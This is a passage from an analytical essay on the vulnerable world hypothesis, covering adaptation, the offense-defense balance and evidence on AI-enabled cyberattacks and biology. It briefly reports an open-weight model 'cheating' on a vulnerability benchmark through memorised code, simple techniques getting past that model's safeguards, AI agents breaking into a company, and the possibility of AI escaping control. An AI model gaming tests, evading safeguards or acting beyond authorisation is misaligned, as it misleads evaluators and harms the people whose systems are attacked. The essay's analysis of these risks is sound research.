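One part of the charge does apply to the paper itself. Bostrom may grade the inputs carefully, but the output is a yes or a no. A technology counts as a vulnerability only if it makes devastation extremely likely, and an outcome counts as devastation only if deaths reach 15 per cent or the economy collapses. That is harmless in a definition, which has to draw a line somewhere, but it causes trouble when he uses the line to judge whether a remedy is any good.

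### How much fewer attackers would help

This happens in Bostrom's estimate that halving the apocalyptic residual would remove only 5 or 10 per cent of the risk. Statisticians call his assumption, that every order of magnitude in the number of attackers needed is equally likely, a log-uniform prior. (A prior is a spread of probabilities that someone adopts before seeing much evidence.)

On that prior, cutting a residual of *R* people by a factor *f* removes a share of the risk equal to log(*f*) divided by log(*R*). The base-10 logarithm of 2 is 0.301, so halving removes 0.301/3, or 10 per cent, if the prior covers three orders of magnitude, and 5 per cent if it covers six. Bigger cuts do better:

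| Cut in the residual | Risk removed if the prior covers 3 orders of magnitude | Risk removed if it covers 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 10% | 5% |
| Tenfold | 33% | 17% |
| Hundredfold | 67% | 33% |

Even a hundredfold cut, which would be extremely hard to achieve, would leave two thirds of the risk on the wider prior. Bostrom therefore has a reason to expect that changing people's motives won't be enough. But the arithmetic applies only to cases where a vulnerability has already turned up, so it gives no reason to think that one will.

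The 15 per cent threshold matters a lot here too. To explain his prior, Bostrom supposes that some technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, and he treats death tolls of one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion and everyone alive as roughly equally likely. To kill 1.2 billion people, about 15 per cent of the world's population, attackers would need 1,200, 120, 12, 2 or 1 successful attacks respectively.

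Suppose the residual is 8,000 people, each of whom succeeds exactly once, and no two kill the same victims. Cutting the residual to 4,000 prevents devastation in none of the five cases, because 4,000 is still more than 1,200. Yet with the million-death weapon, 8,000 attackers could kill everybody on Earth and 4,000 could kill half, so the cut would save about four billion lives. Cutting the residual to 800 does prevent devastation by that weapon, if the economy somehow holds up, but 800 million people die. A measure that counts the first cut as a complete failure and the second as a complete success is too crude for deciding which remedies are worth having.

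The prior itself is open to question as well. Giving each tenfold range the same weight is a common way to express ignorance about a quantity's size, and Bostrom says only that we should "arguably" use a fairly uniform prior of this sort. But it makes a weapon with which one person can kill everybody as likely as one with which they can kill a million. Someone might reasonably think that each tenfold increase in deadliness is harder to achieve than the last, and make each step half as likely as the one before. Here is what that does to the five cases:

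| Residual cut from 8,000 to | Devastation averted if all five cases are equally likely | Averted if each case is half as likely as the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 800 | 20% | 52% |
| 80 | 40% | 77% |
| 8 | 60% | 90% |

Both columns are guesses about inventions that don't exist yet, and nobody has evidence that the last column is right. But the value of a tenfold cut more than doubles between them.

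The economist Robin Hanson, in a 2018 blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts the common belief that small groups are becoming able to do more and more damage through guns, germs, planes or hacking. He had not seen a data series showing such a trend. He cites the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than they could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of how lethal weapons could be in theory. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed big support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do.

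This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks the dangerous end of the prior is getting closer, but it isn't decisive. One of Hanson's readers replied that thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to build. The cost of destruction may also depend less on nature than on what people have learned to make. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates that the electricity equivalent to a kilotonne of explosive energy would cost around $50,000, while the American B83 nuclear bomb cost only about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars, including its development and testing. Energy clearly isn't what makes nuclear weapons expensive. If a new discovery removed whatever does make them expensive, nobody could have predicted it from past prices.

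Hanson's broader worry is that "bad cases make bad law". Extreme, unlikely scenarios that favour more government are hard to weigh against ones that favour less. The table above shows the same difficulty on a small scale, since most of the disagreement is about how much weight to give the one or two worst weapons.

### Gradual causes and sudden effects

The result might change suddenly even if every input changes gradually. Hunter's *The Buckling World Hypothesis* illustrates this with a plastic ruler. If you hold the ruler flat between your hands and push the ends towards each other, it stays straight at first and springs back if nudged. Past a certain force, straightness becomes unstable and the ruler bows up or down.

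In Hunter's model, technological progress corresponds to the force and state power to the curvature. State power here means the state's capacity to prevent and mitigate threats to its security. When technology is modest, states settle at a middling level of power, because a would-be tyrant can't watch people closely enough to foresee a revolt and citizens lack the means to overwhelm the state. Beyond some threshold, individuals can threaten the state all the time, and the middle position, where most countries are today, is no longer stable. Some governments respond with mass surveillance, as the United States did on a smaller scale after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and become too strong to overthrow. Others collapse, and the dangerous technology that remains makes order very hard to restore.

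This roughly illustrates the trilemma, with tyranny on one side and disaster on the other. It shows that a defender can grant that technology advances in small steps and still expect a forced choice at the end. But the ruler isn't evidence that societies behave this way. Hunter concedes that the model reduces a wide range of vulnerabilities to one threshold, ignores people's ability to choose safer technologies, and may be too deterministic, since a civilization can resist in ways a ruler can't.

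The physics of rulers also supports the critics more than the model suggests. In the standard theory, a strip pushed just past the threshold bends a little, and it bends further as the force increases. The bend grows quickly, so a force 1.5 per cent above the threshold moves the middle of a 30-centimetre ruler by about 3 centimetres. But intermediate shapes are possible, and a society might likewise end up with somewhat more surveillance and somewhat more disorder instead of total surveillance or total disorder.

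Contagious disease is a better-understood example of a threshold. The size of an outbreak depends on how many others each infected person infects on average. If the number is 0.5, one case leads to about two cases in total, and if it is 0.9, to about ten. At 1.1, in the simplest epidemic model, about 18 per cent of the population is infected before the outbreak ends, which for the whole world is over a billion people. A small increase from 0.9 to 1.1 therefore changes the harm from bounded to unbounded.

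When each case infects about one other person on average, a slightly more transmissible germ can do much more damage, and a modest precaution can do much more good. A precaution that cuts transmission by a fifth lowers that average from 1.1 to 0.88, and the outbreak dies out. The same precaution lowers an average of 5 only to 4, and in the simple model nearly everyone still catches the disease. Partial measures can therefore help far more or far less than their size suggests, and nobody can tell which without knowing something about the particular germ.

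### Between a friendly world and a vulnerable one

Many technology enthusiasts hold, without stating it, a view that Nielsen calls the Friendly World Hypothesis. In one simple formulation, the hypothesis is that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are now. Nielsen says he implicitly believed something like this for most of his life, but that Bostrom's hypothesis has made him less sure.

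Nielsen could have defined a friendly world as any world that isn't vulnerable, so that exactly one of the two hypotheses had to be true. He preferred a position that is interesting in its own right, with a continuum between the two. Someone who puts the chance of such a technology at 30 per cent believes neither hypothesis. As worded, both hypotheses could also be true. Bostrom's is about devastation and Nielsen's is about civilization being extinguished, so both could hold if some invention made it almost certain that a quarter of humanity would die, but the rest recovered.

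The continuum matters for the trilemma because most people presumably belong somewhere in the middle, which doesn't obviously call for either extreme policy. Nielsen calls Bostrom's proposal for extensive surveillance an extreme solution, best considered if the hypothesis is very likely true and some catastrophic technology is imminent. He suspects there are other ways out but doesn't describe any in detail.

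Nielsen doesn't think the middle is comfortable, however, because people can be wrong about where they are. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains thinly coated with magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But magnesium burns hot enough to break carbon dioxide apart and release more oxygen. Once someone understood enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, they could start a fire that spread across the sands and burned everything in its path. Nielsen has only done basic checks on the chemistry, but the example doesn't need to be exact. Until the first such fire, a chart of the damage one person can do on that planet would be flat, and the inhabitants could wrongly find that reassuring.

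On Earth the same spark might burn down a house. Nielsen used to think that the laws of physics, together with a civilization's level of technology, determined whether a cheap and catastrophic weapon was possible. He now considers that too simple. Whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can already make antibodies against it, and fire is much less dangerous where there are fire-resistant materials, firefighters and building codes. If so, the people a weapon threatens can change its *D*.

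## The objection that societies adapt

People who argue for the trilemma often describe in detail how weapons will become cheaper, deadlier and easier to get, but then picture an attacker using them against today's hospitals, power grids and vaccine stocks. Critics object that the targets will have changed too. People have time to prepare for a danger they see coming, and they can often learn from the first attacks if they don't foresee it.

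Nielsen takes a similar view of technology in general. Because a weapon's destructive power depends on the technologies and institutions around it, he reads the vulnerable world hypothesis as a claim about combinations of these. The question is which combinations a civilization can reach, given how it governs itself, and whether it will probably pass through one in which catastrophe is almost inevitable. A civilization that was safe before a discovery, and would be safe again thirty years later once it had a defence, could still be destroyed in between.

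*The Adaptability Dividend* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, starts from a choice much like the trilemma, in which governments must tolerate more risk or abandon liberty. It argues that free societies handle new threats better than authoritarian ones because millions of people can try out different responses. Its main example is Covid-19. China at first suppressed information about the outbreak, while private companies elsewhere developed the mRNA vaccines. But governments also paid for some of the research and ordered doses in advance. The vaccines came into use about a year after the virus appeared, which would have been far too late for a disease that spread as fast as Covid-19 and killed most of the people it infected.

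### Where a society can intervene

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation more exactly, as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability. Training a system to refuse dangerous requests doesn't count, because that changes the capability itself. Limiting who can use the system doesn't count either. The paper calls such measures "capability-modifying" and compares them to cutting carbon emissions, and adaptation to preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

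In their framework, harm follows a chain from the development of a capability to its final impact, and a society can intervene just before each step. One of their examples is a terrorist attack on critical infrastructure, here a power grid:

| Step | What happens | What could prevent or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds an AI system that is good at finding flaws in software | Training the system to refuse dangerous requests |
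| Diffusion | The system becomes available to terrorists | Releasing it in stages, or only through a service the company controls |
| Use | The terrorists attack a power grid with it | *Avoidance:* detecting intruders early, international agreements to prosecute them |
| Initial harm | The grid goes down | *Defence:* using AI to find and repair flaws first, sharing warnings between operators |
| Impact | Patients die and businesses lose money | *Remedy:* backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid, compensation |

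Only the last three rows describe adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and make no claim about how well they would work.

Avoidance reduces the number of attempted attacks, defence reduces the share that succeed (*s*), and remedy reduces the damage from each success (*D*). Suppose, with invented numbers, that terrorists attack a country's grid ten times a year, three attacks succeed, and each resulting blackout kills 1,000 people. If avoidance halves the attempts, defence cuts the success rate from 30 to 10 per cent, and backup power cuts the deaths per blackout to 200, yearly deaths fall from 3,000 to 100.

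If a single success would end civilization, remedy is no use. The same avoidance and defence still cut the expected number of successes from 3 to 0.5 a year, but that leaves a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe in the first year.

Avoidance can also look a lot like policing. It includes threats of punishment and limits on the resources an attack requires, so a society that adapts in this sense may still monitor computer networks and put people in prison. But it doesn't have to watch everybody or keep the technology away from the public.

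Bernardi and colleagues think restricting AI capabilities gets harder as AI becomes cheaper. The computing for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Small teams can also cheaply remove the safeguards from a model if they have a copy of it, and somebody leaked Meta's Llama model online a week after researchers got access to it. Restrictions also get in the way of good uses. Removing virology from a system's knowledge so that it can't help a terrorist make a virus would also stop it from helping students and vaccine researchers with the subject.

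Their historical examples of adaptation are the falls in smoking and in pedestrian collisions in the United Kingdom, the second helped by speed limits and safety campaigns. These are real successes, but they show that societies can adapt to hazards that don't seek out weak points, which is easier than adapting to an opponent. A terrorist looks for the weakest target, and Nielsen points out that people who understand a technology well can search for its dangerous uses far more efficiently than chance would find them.

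Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean the capacity to identify risks, choose responses, carry them out and check whether they work. This process can be slow. Measures against smoking, for example, took decades even after people widely understood the danger. Bernardi and colleagues themselves warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them, and that some damage may be irreversible if it goes unchecked even briefly.

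### Using the time before a capability spreads

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), accepts most of the case for policing. She agrees that AI could make it much easier to attack infrastructure or use new bioweapons, that some people will try, that society can't reliably stop them at present, and that one successful attack could kill thousands or millions. She rejects only the conclusion that governments must therefore indefinitely prevent the technology from spreading.

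Toner's reason is that matching any fixed level of AI ability keeps getting cheaper. A terrorist needs only a system that is good enough, not the best one. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first inspectors could watch the big enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

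Toner suggests that society should use the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's appearance in the most advanced systems and its wide availability. In that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They can help the operators of power grids and waterworks change their security practices, and put the newest AI into defensive software before attackers have anything as good. Against biological attacks, they can stockpile protective equipment, screen orders for synthetic DNA and invest in drugs that work against many viruses. Toner says she is no expert in either field and means these suggestions only as a sketch.

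Companies can make a buffer end later by delaying open releases, which Toner supports as a limited kind of nonproliferation, and researchers can make it start earlier by forecasting dangerous capabilities sooner. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving meaningful help.

The plan works best if preparation finishes before the buffer runs out, but a late defence may still be worth having. Suppose preparation takes three years and the buffer lasts two, leaving society exposed for a year. If attackers succeed three times a year on average and kill 10,000 people each time, about 30,000 people die during the delay, but the defence saves lives in every later year. If a single success is enough for a catastrophe, the chance of one during that year is 95 per cent. If attacks are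 a hundred times rarer, the chance is 3 per cent, and speeding up the defence is clearly better than giving up on it.

Some weapons may come with no buffer. AI systems have one because the first system with a new capability needs a huge computing cluster. In Bostrom's easy nukes story, the first bomb is as cheap as the thousandth. AI could help somebody discover a recipe for a weapon like that. The recipe might be short enough to email, so delaying the AI system's release wouldn't delay the recipe's spread once somebody had it.

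Toner lists ways adaptation could fail. A new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, or several threats might arrive together during an economic and geopolitical crisis. If AI advances that quickly, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". Still, she thinks people will gain more by using the buffers well than by trying to restrict access forever.

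### Making defence easier

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to change the balance between attack and defence directly. His proposal, "d/acc" (decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration), is to speed up technologies that favour defence but don't give more power to central authorities. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues that these two aims belong together because liberal and democratic institutions do best where defence is easy. Where defence is hard, he expects a period of war of all against all, and eventually rule by the strongest.

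Buterin therefore agrees with much of the trilemma. He too thinks an offense-dominant world is bad for freedom, and concludes that people should make the world less offense-dominant. Bostrom also wants protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones, but he doesn't trust this to be enough.

Companies will probably spend too little on defences that also protect outsiders. A company that cleans the air in its own office protects its staff, but it gets nothing for the infections it prevents elsewhere. Nielsen notes that many kinds of safety have this problem and that neither Bostrom nor Buterin explains how to make markets supply enough of them. As one remedy, he considers a tax on technologies that harm bystanders, including a possible "AI danger tax". He is also uneasy about answering every technological danger with more technology, because this gives power to the people who build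 and understand it. Decentralized defences may not prevent that if only a small class of experts can design them.

Critics also say that Buterin relies on examples of problems that left time to respond. Smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer did damage for years while people worked out what to do. If a weapon causes a catastrophe on its first use, people have no chance to learn from earlier damage and prevent it.

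Defenders also face the many-to-one problem, because an attacker needs only one success. This is serious for bombs, since protecting London does nothing for Leeds, but less so for diseases. In the simplest model, if each case would infect three other people, an outbreak shrinks once just over two thirds of the population is immune. Defenders also have far more people and money, because hardly anyone wants civilization to end. But these advantages don't help if nobody can make a vaccine in time.

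### Resilience in "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and reject scenarios in which it suddenly escapes human control.

They argue that an AI system often can't tell whether it is helping with something harmful. A request for a persuasive email might come from a marketing department or from a criminal planning a phishing attack, in which a fake message tricks somebody into giving up a password. The system would be useless if it refused every such request, but it will help the criminal if it accepts them. The best protections against phishing are outside the AI system, and include email filters, browser warnings about malicious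 websites and staff training. These all predate current AI systems, and defenders can strengthen them.

Narayanan and Kapoor define resilience more broadly than Bernardi and colleagues do, as the capacity of a system to deal with harm. They include preparations that limit damage and those that make it less likely after a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model. Much of what they recommend, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, should be useful whether or not they are right about AI. But they also favour open models and competition between developers, which they admit could make a superintelligent system harder to control. On that point, a society can't fully prepare for both the future they expect and one with superintelligent AI.

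They object to restricting access mainly because it creates a single point of failure. One leak can undo safety that depends on keeping a model secret. And if many businesses use the same few approved models, one flaw can expose them all, as happened in the 2000s when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay by the same two writers, supports this with the history of computer security. Tools that find software flaws far faster than any unaided human have been free to download for years. Attackers and defenders could both use them, but defenders had better access to the software they were testing. The internet survived without governments restricting access to computers.

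Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers had a large advantage for a while, when fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping websites and search engines. They expect AI to cause similar trouble for schools, hospitals and power grids with weak defences. They also concede that their forecast of slow economic change depends on how long organizations take to adopt new tools, and that attackers don't have to wait for this as a hospital does, with its budgets, contracts and old equipment. This matters a good deal for the trilemma, because slow adoption might delay the benefits of AI and the defences against it while doing little to delay attacks.

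According to the essay, governments haven't already invested in resilience, despite its usefulness, for political reasons. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while the US president can act alone to restrict a few companies. This explanation is plausible, but it partly supports the trilemma's defenders, because a society that could adapt but doesn't is in as much danger as one that can't.

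### An urn with antidotes

Some admirers of technological progress accept Bostrom's urn but draw the opposite conclusion. They point out that one invention can change how dangerous another is. A cheap, effective vaccine could turn an engineered virus from a black ball into a grey one. If the urn contains an antidote to every black ball, a civilization is safe as long as it draws each antidote before the black ball or at the same time.

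The smallest example is an urn with one black ball and one antidote. A civilization that draws them one at a time has a 50 per cent chance of getting the black ball first, which in this model means ruin. If it draws both together, it is safe. Refusing to draw only delays ruin, because a natural disaster would eventually destroy a civilization that stopped inventing things. The model's supporters conclude that more people should be inventing more things at once, and that central control over research is likely to hold back antidotes along with weapons.

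The benefit is smaller in a larger urn than this example suggests. If *n* balls are drawn in equal batches of *k*, an antidote has a (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1) chance of being in the same batch as its black ball. Otherwise it is equally likely to come before or after. The chance that it arrives in time is therefore 1/2 + (*k* − 1)/(2(*n* − 1)). With 100 balls, drawing ten at a time instead of one raises that chance from 50 to about 55 per cent. If ten of the balls are black, the chance that all ten antidotes arrive in time is still only about 0.2 per cent.

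Speed helps more if a black ball doesn't cause ruin immediately. Suppose an antidote arrives ten years after the black ball, and the risk of ruin is 10 per cent in each year between. The chance of surviving the gap is 0.9^10, or 35 per cent. If all research goes twice as fast, the gap lasts five years and the chance rises to 59 per cent.

This advice assumes that the antidote works as soon as somebody invents it, but a new vaccine protects nobody until factories have made it and people have been injected, and faster research may do little to shorten that delay. The urn model implies that we should reach the next invention sooner, which also conflicts with Toner's advice to allow more time between a danger's appearance and its spread so that institutions can catch up. Speed may help if the missing defence has yet to be invented, but if it already exists and a thousand waterworks haven't installed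 it, speed mainly brings the next threat before they have dealt with this one.

The model's most important assumption is that every black ball has an antidote. Its supporters think the enormous number of harmless inventions makes this almost certain, but a large number doesn't guarantee that any of them counters a particular weapon cheaply enough. If viruses cost attackers $5 per infection, defenders might manage with vaccines at $1 a dose, but not with vaccines at $10,000. Bostrom thinks some weapons could keep their advantage even when all the relevant technology is mature. Assuming that an affordable antidote always exists denies premise 4 of the trilemma, so the model shows that progress could lower the risk if premise 4 is false, but gives little reason to think it is.

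### When progress makes a society fragile

Adaptation can make people safer, but David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) suggests that technological societies may also become more fragile. Manheim argues that a certain kind of complexity causes this fragility, which could become a catastrophic risk in its own right, perhaps an unavoidable one. He treats it as a form of Bostrom's vulnerable world that doesn't require a particular superweapon, because a combination of ordinary failures might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

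A town with its own wells and wood stoves can manage without electricity for some time. A modern city needs electricity to pump water, run hospitals and take payment for food, so the same blackout does more damage. In the earlier arithmetic, *D* has risen even though the attacker's weapon is no better.

Defences can add to the problem. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. Nobody had attacked the computers, which failed together because they all had the same protection.

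This is a good objection to the idea that societies become more resilient automatically, but it is weaker against deliberate adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues recommend infrastructure with separate parts and spare capacity, so that one failure doesn't cause the next. Spare capacity costs money every year, though, and looks wasteful until something goes wrong, so firms and governments under pressure will be tempted to cut it.

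### Which harms a society can adapt to

The objection is strong for most attacks that do bounded harm, including cyberattacks on hospitals or grids that can be repaired. Even defences that are late, incomplete and uneven between towns can save many lives, and the survivors can learn from each attack. Surveillance of everybody would need a much stronger justification than the risk of such attacks.

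Easy nukes are an awkward exception because, although each bomb does limited harm, there could be hundreds, and people can't rebuild cities that fast. Supporters of the urn model suggest blast-resistant buildings or living much further apart. That is adaptation too, but a society that had to abandon its cities might reasonably prefer some surveillance.

With contagious diseases, much depends on what is in place before the outbreak. If a germ isn't very contagious, clean indoor air and good masks can end the outbreak even if nobody recognizes the germ. If it spreads much more easily, the same measures only slow it down while people develop a vaccine. That delay could be decisive, but it doesn't help if nobody can develop one.

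Adaptation fails against a weapon that does irreversible damage before anyone can respond, unless a suitable defence already exists. A fire spreading across the magnesium sands of Nielsen's imaginary planet would do such damage, and the inhabitants could prepare for it only if they understood the danger before anyone lit it.

Critics disagree about whether this objection also applies to an AI system that escapes human control. Toner excludes this danger from her argument because humanity has long experience of bad people getting better tools, but none of machines more capable than itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think that secure infrastructure and the other defences against human attackers would also protect people from a misbehaving AI system. Their confidence depends on their view that people can keep such systems under control, so it will do little to reassure anyone who expects AI to get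 around those defences faster than people can repair them.

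## Evidence on whether defence can keep up

Nobody can test in advance whether a society would adapt to a new weapon in time, but researchers have measured relevant factors such as how fast attackers' tools improve, how much those tools help beginners, and how long defences take to arrive. Most of the recent evidence concerns cyberattacks and disease, and defenders look considerably better off against cyberattacks than against disease.

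### Why more investment can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that the balance can shift as both sides invest more, even if the ratio of their spending stays the same. On their account, offense-dominance is not simply a fixed property of a technology, though people often treat it as one.

Their simplest example is a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border is nearly useless because invaders can go round it, so doubling its length makes it much more than twice as effective. Before the Second World War, France built the Maginot Line, a string of fortifications along part of its eastern border, and Germany exploited the gap at Belgium. Cost seems to have been a significant reason the line went no further. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore find it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both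 sides had invested twice as much.

They apply the same idea to "zero-days", which are software flaws that the software's developers and users don't yet know about. Suppose a system has *F* flaws. The attacker finds *a* of them and the defender finds *d*, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number is *a* × (1 − *d*/*F*). This is what happens in a system with 100 flaws if both sides get better at finding them at the same rate:

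| Flaws each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker has found, on average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

Better tools for everyone give the attacker more flaws to exploit up to the halfway point, and fewer beyond it. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern wherever fully protecting a point makes it safe, a defender with enough resources can protect every point, and a defender with fewer resources has to leave gaps.

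Missile defence probably doesn't follow the pattern, because interceptors sometimes miss and would get in one another's way if a defender launched very many at once. If each interceptor works 80 per cent of the time, ten interceptors facing ten missiles let two through on average, and a hundred facing a hundred let 20 through. Garfinkel and Dafoe are less sure about swarms of drones, like the one in Torres's New York scenario. Defensive drones could hover, coordinate and take on several attackers each, so a large enough swarm might close every gap.

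They leave pathogen attacks to future work. Clean air and good masks, which work against many diseases at once, would probably fit the pattern better than vaccines.

The software model also simplifies by assuming that nobody adds new flaws and that a flaw stops being usable as soon as the defender finds it. As *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out, the encouraging half of the result also assumes that companies will invest in security. Good tools won't help a small hospital that spends nothing on it.

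*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) goes further and doubts that it is useful to ask which side the balance favours, because either way the sensible policy is to shift it towards defence. That seems right for a government choosing what to fund, but the trilemma depends on how far and how fast anyone can shift the balance.

### How quickly AI is getting better at cyberattacks

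The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced AI systems. It tested more than 30 in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. One of its measures is a system's "time horizon", the length of task the system can complete on its own with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) tested AI systems on self-contained tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. Researchers timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80 per cent reliability, meaning it had an estimated 80 per cent chance of completing a task that takes an expert 16 minutes.

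In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which is nearly sixfold growth a year. Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

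The 4.7-month figure depends little on any one model, since leaving one out gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test is now too easy to show how good the best systems are. AISI also limits how much text a system can process per task, which keeps results comparable from year to year but understates what the newest systems can do.

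In AISI's harder tests, called "cyber ranges", a system must carry out a long attack on a simulated network from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No system had completed that range before.

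These ranges make the attacker's job easier because the attacker starts inside the network, nobody is on duty to respond, the usual defensive software is missing, and setting off an alert carries no penalty. AISI cautions that the results don't show how well these systems would do against real networks with good defences, and it is adding active defences to future tests.

Active defences could make a big difference because an attacker has to get past them before somebody notices. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models this as a series of defences. If there are ten and the attacker has a 50 per cent chance of slipping past each one unnoticed, about one attack in a thousand succeeds. If AI speeds up the attacker enough to raise that chance to 60 per cent, about one in 165 succeeds, so a small gain in speed makes success about six times as likely. Four more defences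 would bring the rate back to about where it was. Defenders can also slow an intruder down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions, and attackers often have to move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alerts.

Some test scores may also overstate attackers' abilities. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, planted flaws in existing open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), memorized code contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can compare it with the altered version, but this doesn't help it find a real flaw that was already in the original.

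GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. The model's memory makes its exact level of ability uncertain, but the trend in AISI's measurements is much too steep for memory to explain.

### What defenders have gained

Defenders have used the same systems. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted organizations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could look for flaws before attackers had a comparable model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had comparable abilities. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got around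 GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The paper was published on Anthropic's own website, so Anthropic is vouching for its own programme and criticizing a competitor's product.

Under Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, how much defenders gain from finding ten thousand flaws depends on how many the software had to begin with. Suppose an attacker then finds 100 flaws at random. Defenders would already know, on average, 50 of them if the software started with 20,000 flaws, but only one if it started with a million. Nobody knows the real total, and programmers keep adding to it.

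A flaw remains dangerous after somebody finds it, until the developers have written and released a fix and users have installed it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page from a research organization that tracks AI progress, summarizes an October 2026 test of the gap between writing a fix and releasing it. The developers of the Firefox browser had published the code of some security fixes before the update reached users. The AI model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The simple model leaves out this danger because in it a defender's discovery can never help the attacker. Developers can at least partly remedy the problem by shortening the time between publishing a fix and shipping it.

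Defenders have less control over whether fixes are installed than over producing them. Microsoft released a fix for a serious Windows flaw on 14 March 2017. The WannaCry worm began spreading through that flaw 59 days later and hit computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that it disrupted at least a third of the National Health Service's hospital trusts in England, and that each trust could have protected itself beforehand. On this evidence, the harder problem for defenders is getting thousands of busy organizations to install fixes that already exist, which Hendrycks and colleagues call patch lag.

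Open-weight models can help with that, because a defender can run them cheaply and privately. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used an earlier Zhipu model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who disputes a claim by Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, that systems that stop one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos thinks this is overstated because a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both could be right, since Hugging Face has many employees who understand these systems and most hospitals don't.

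### Whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory

For biology, the trilemma depends first on whether AI gives dangerous skills to many more people. The best direct evidence is a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. About half could use the internet but no AI, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that biologists use as a tool.

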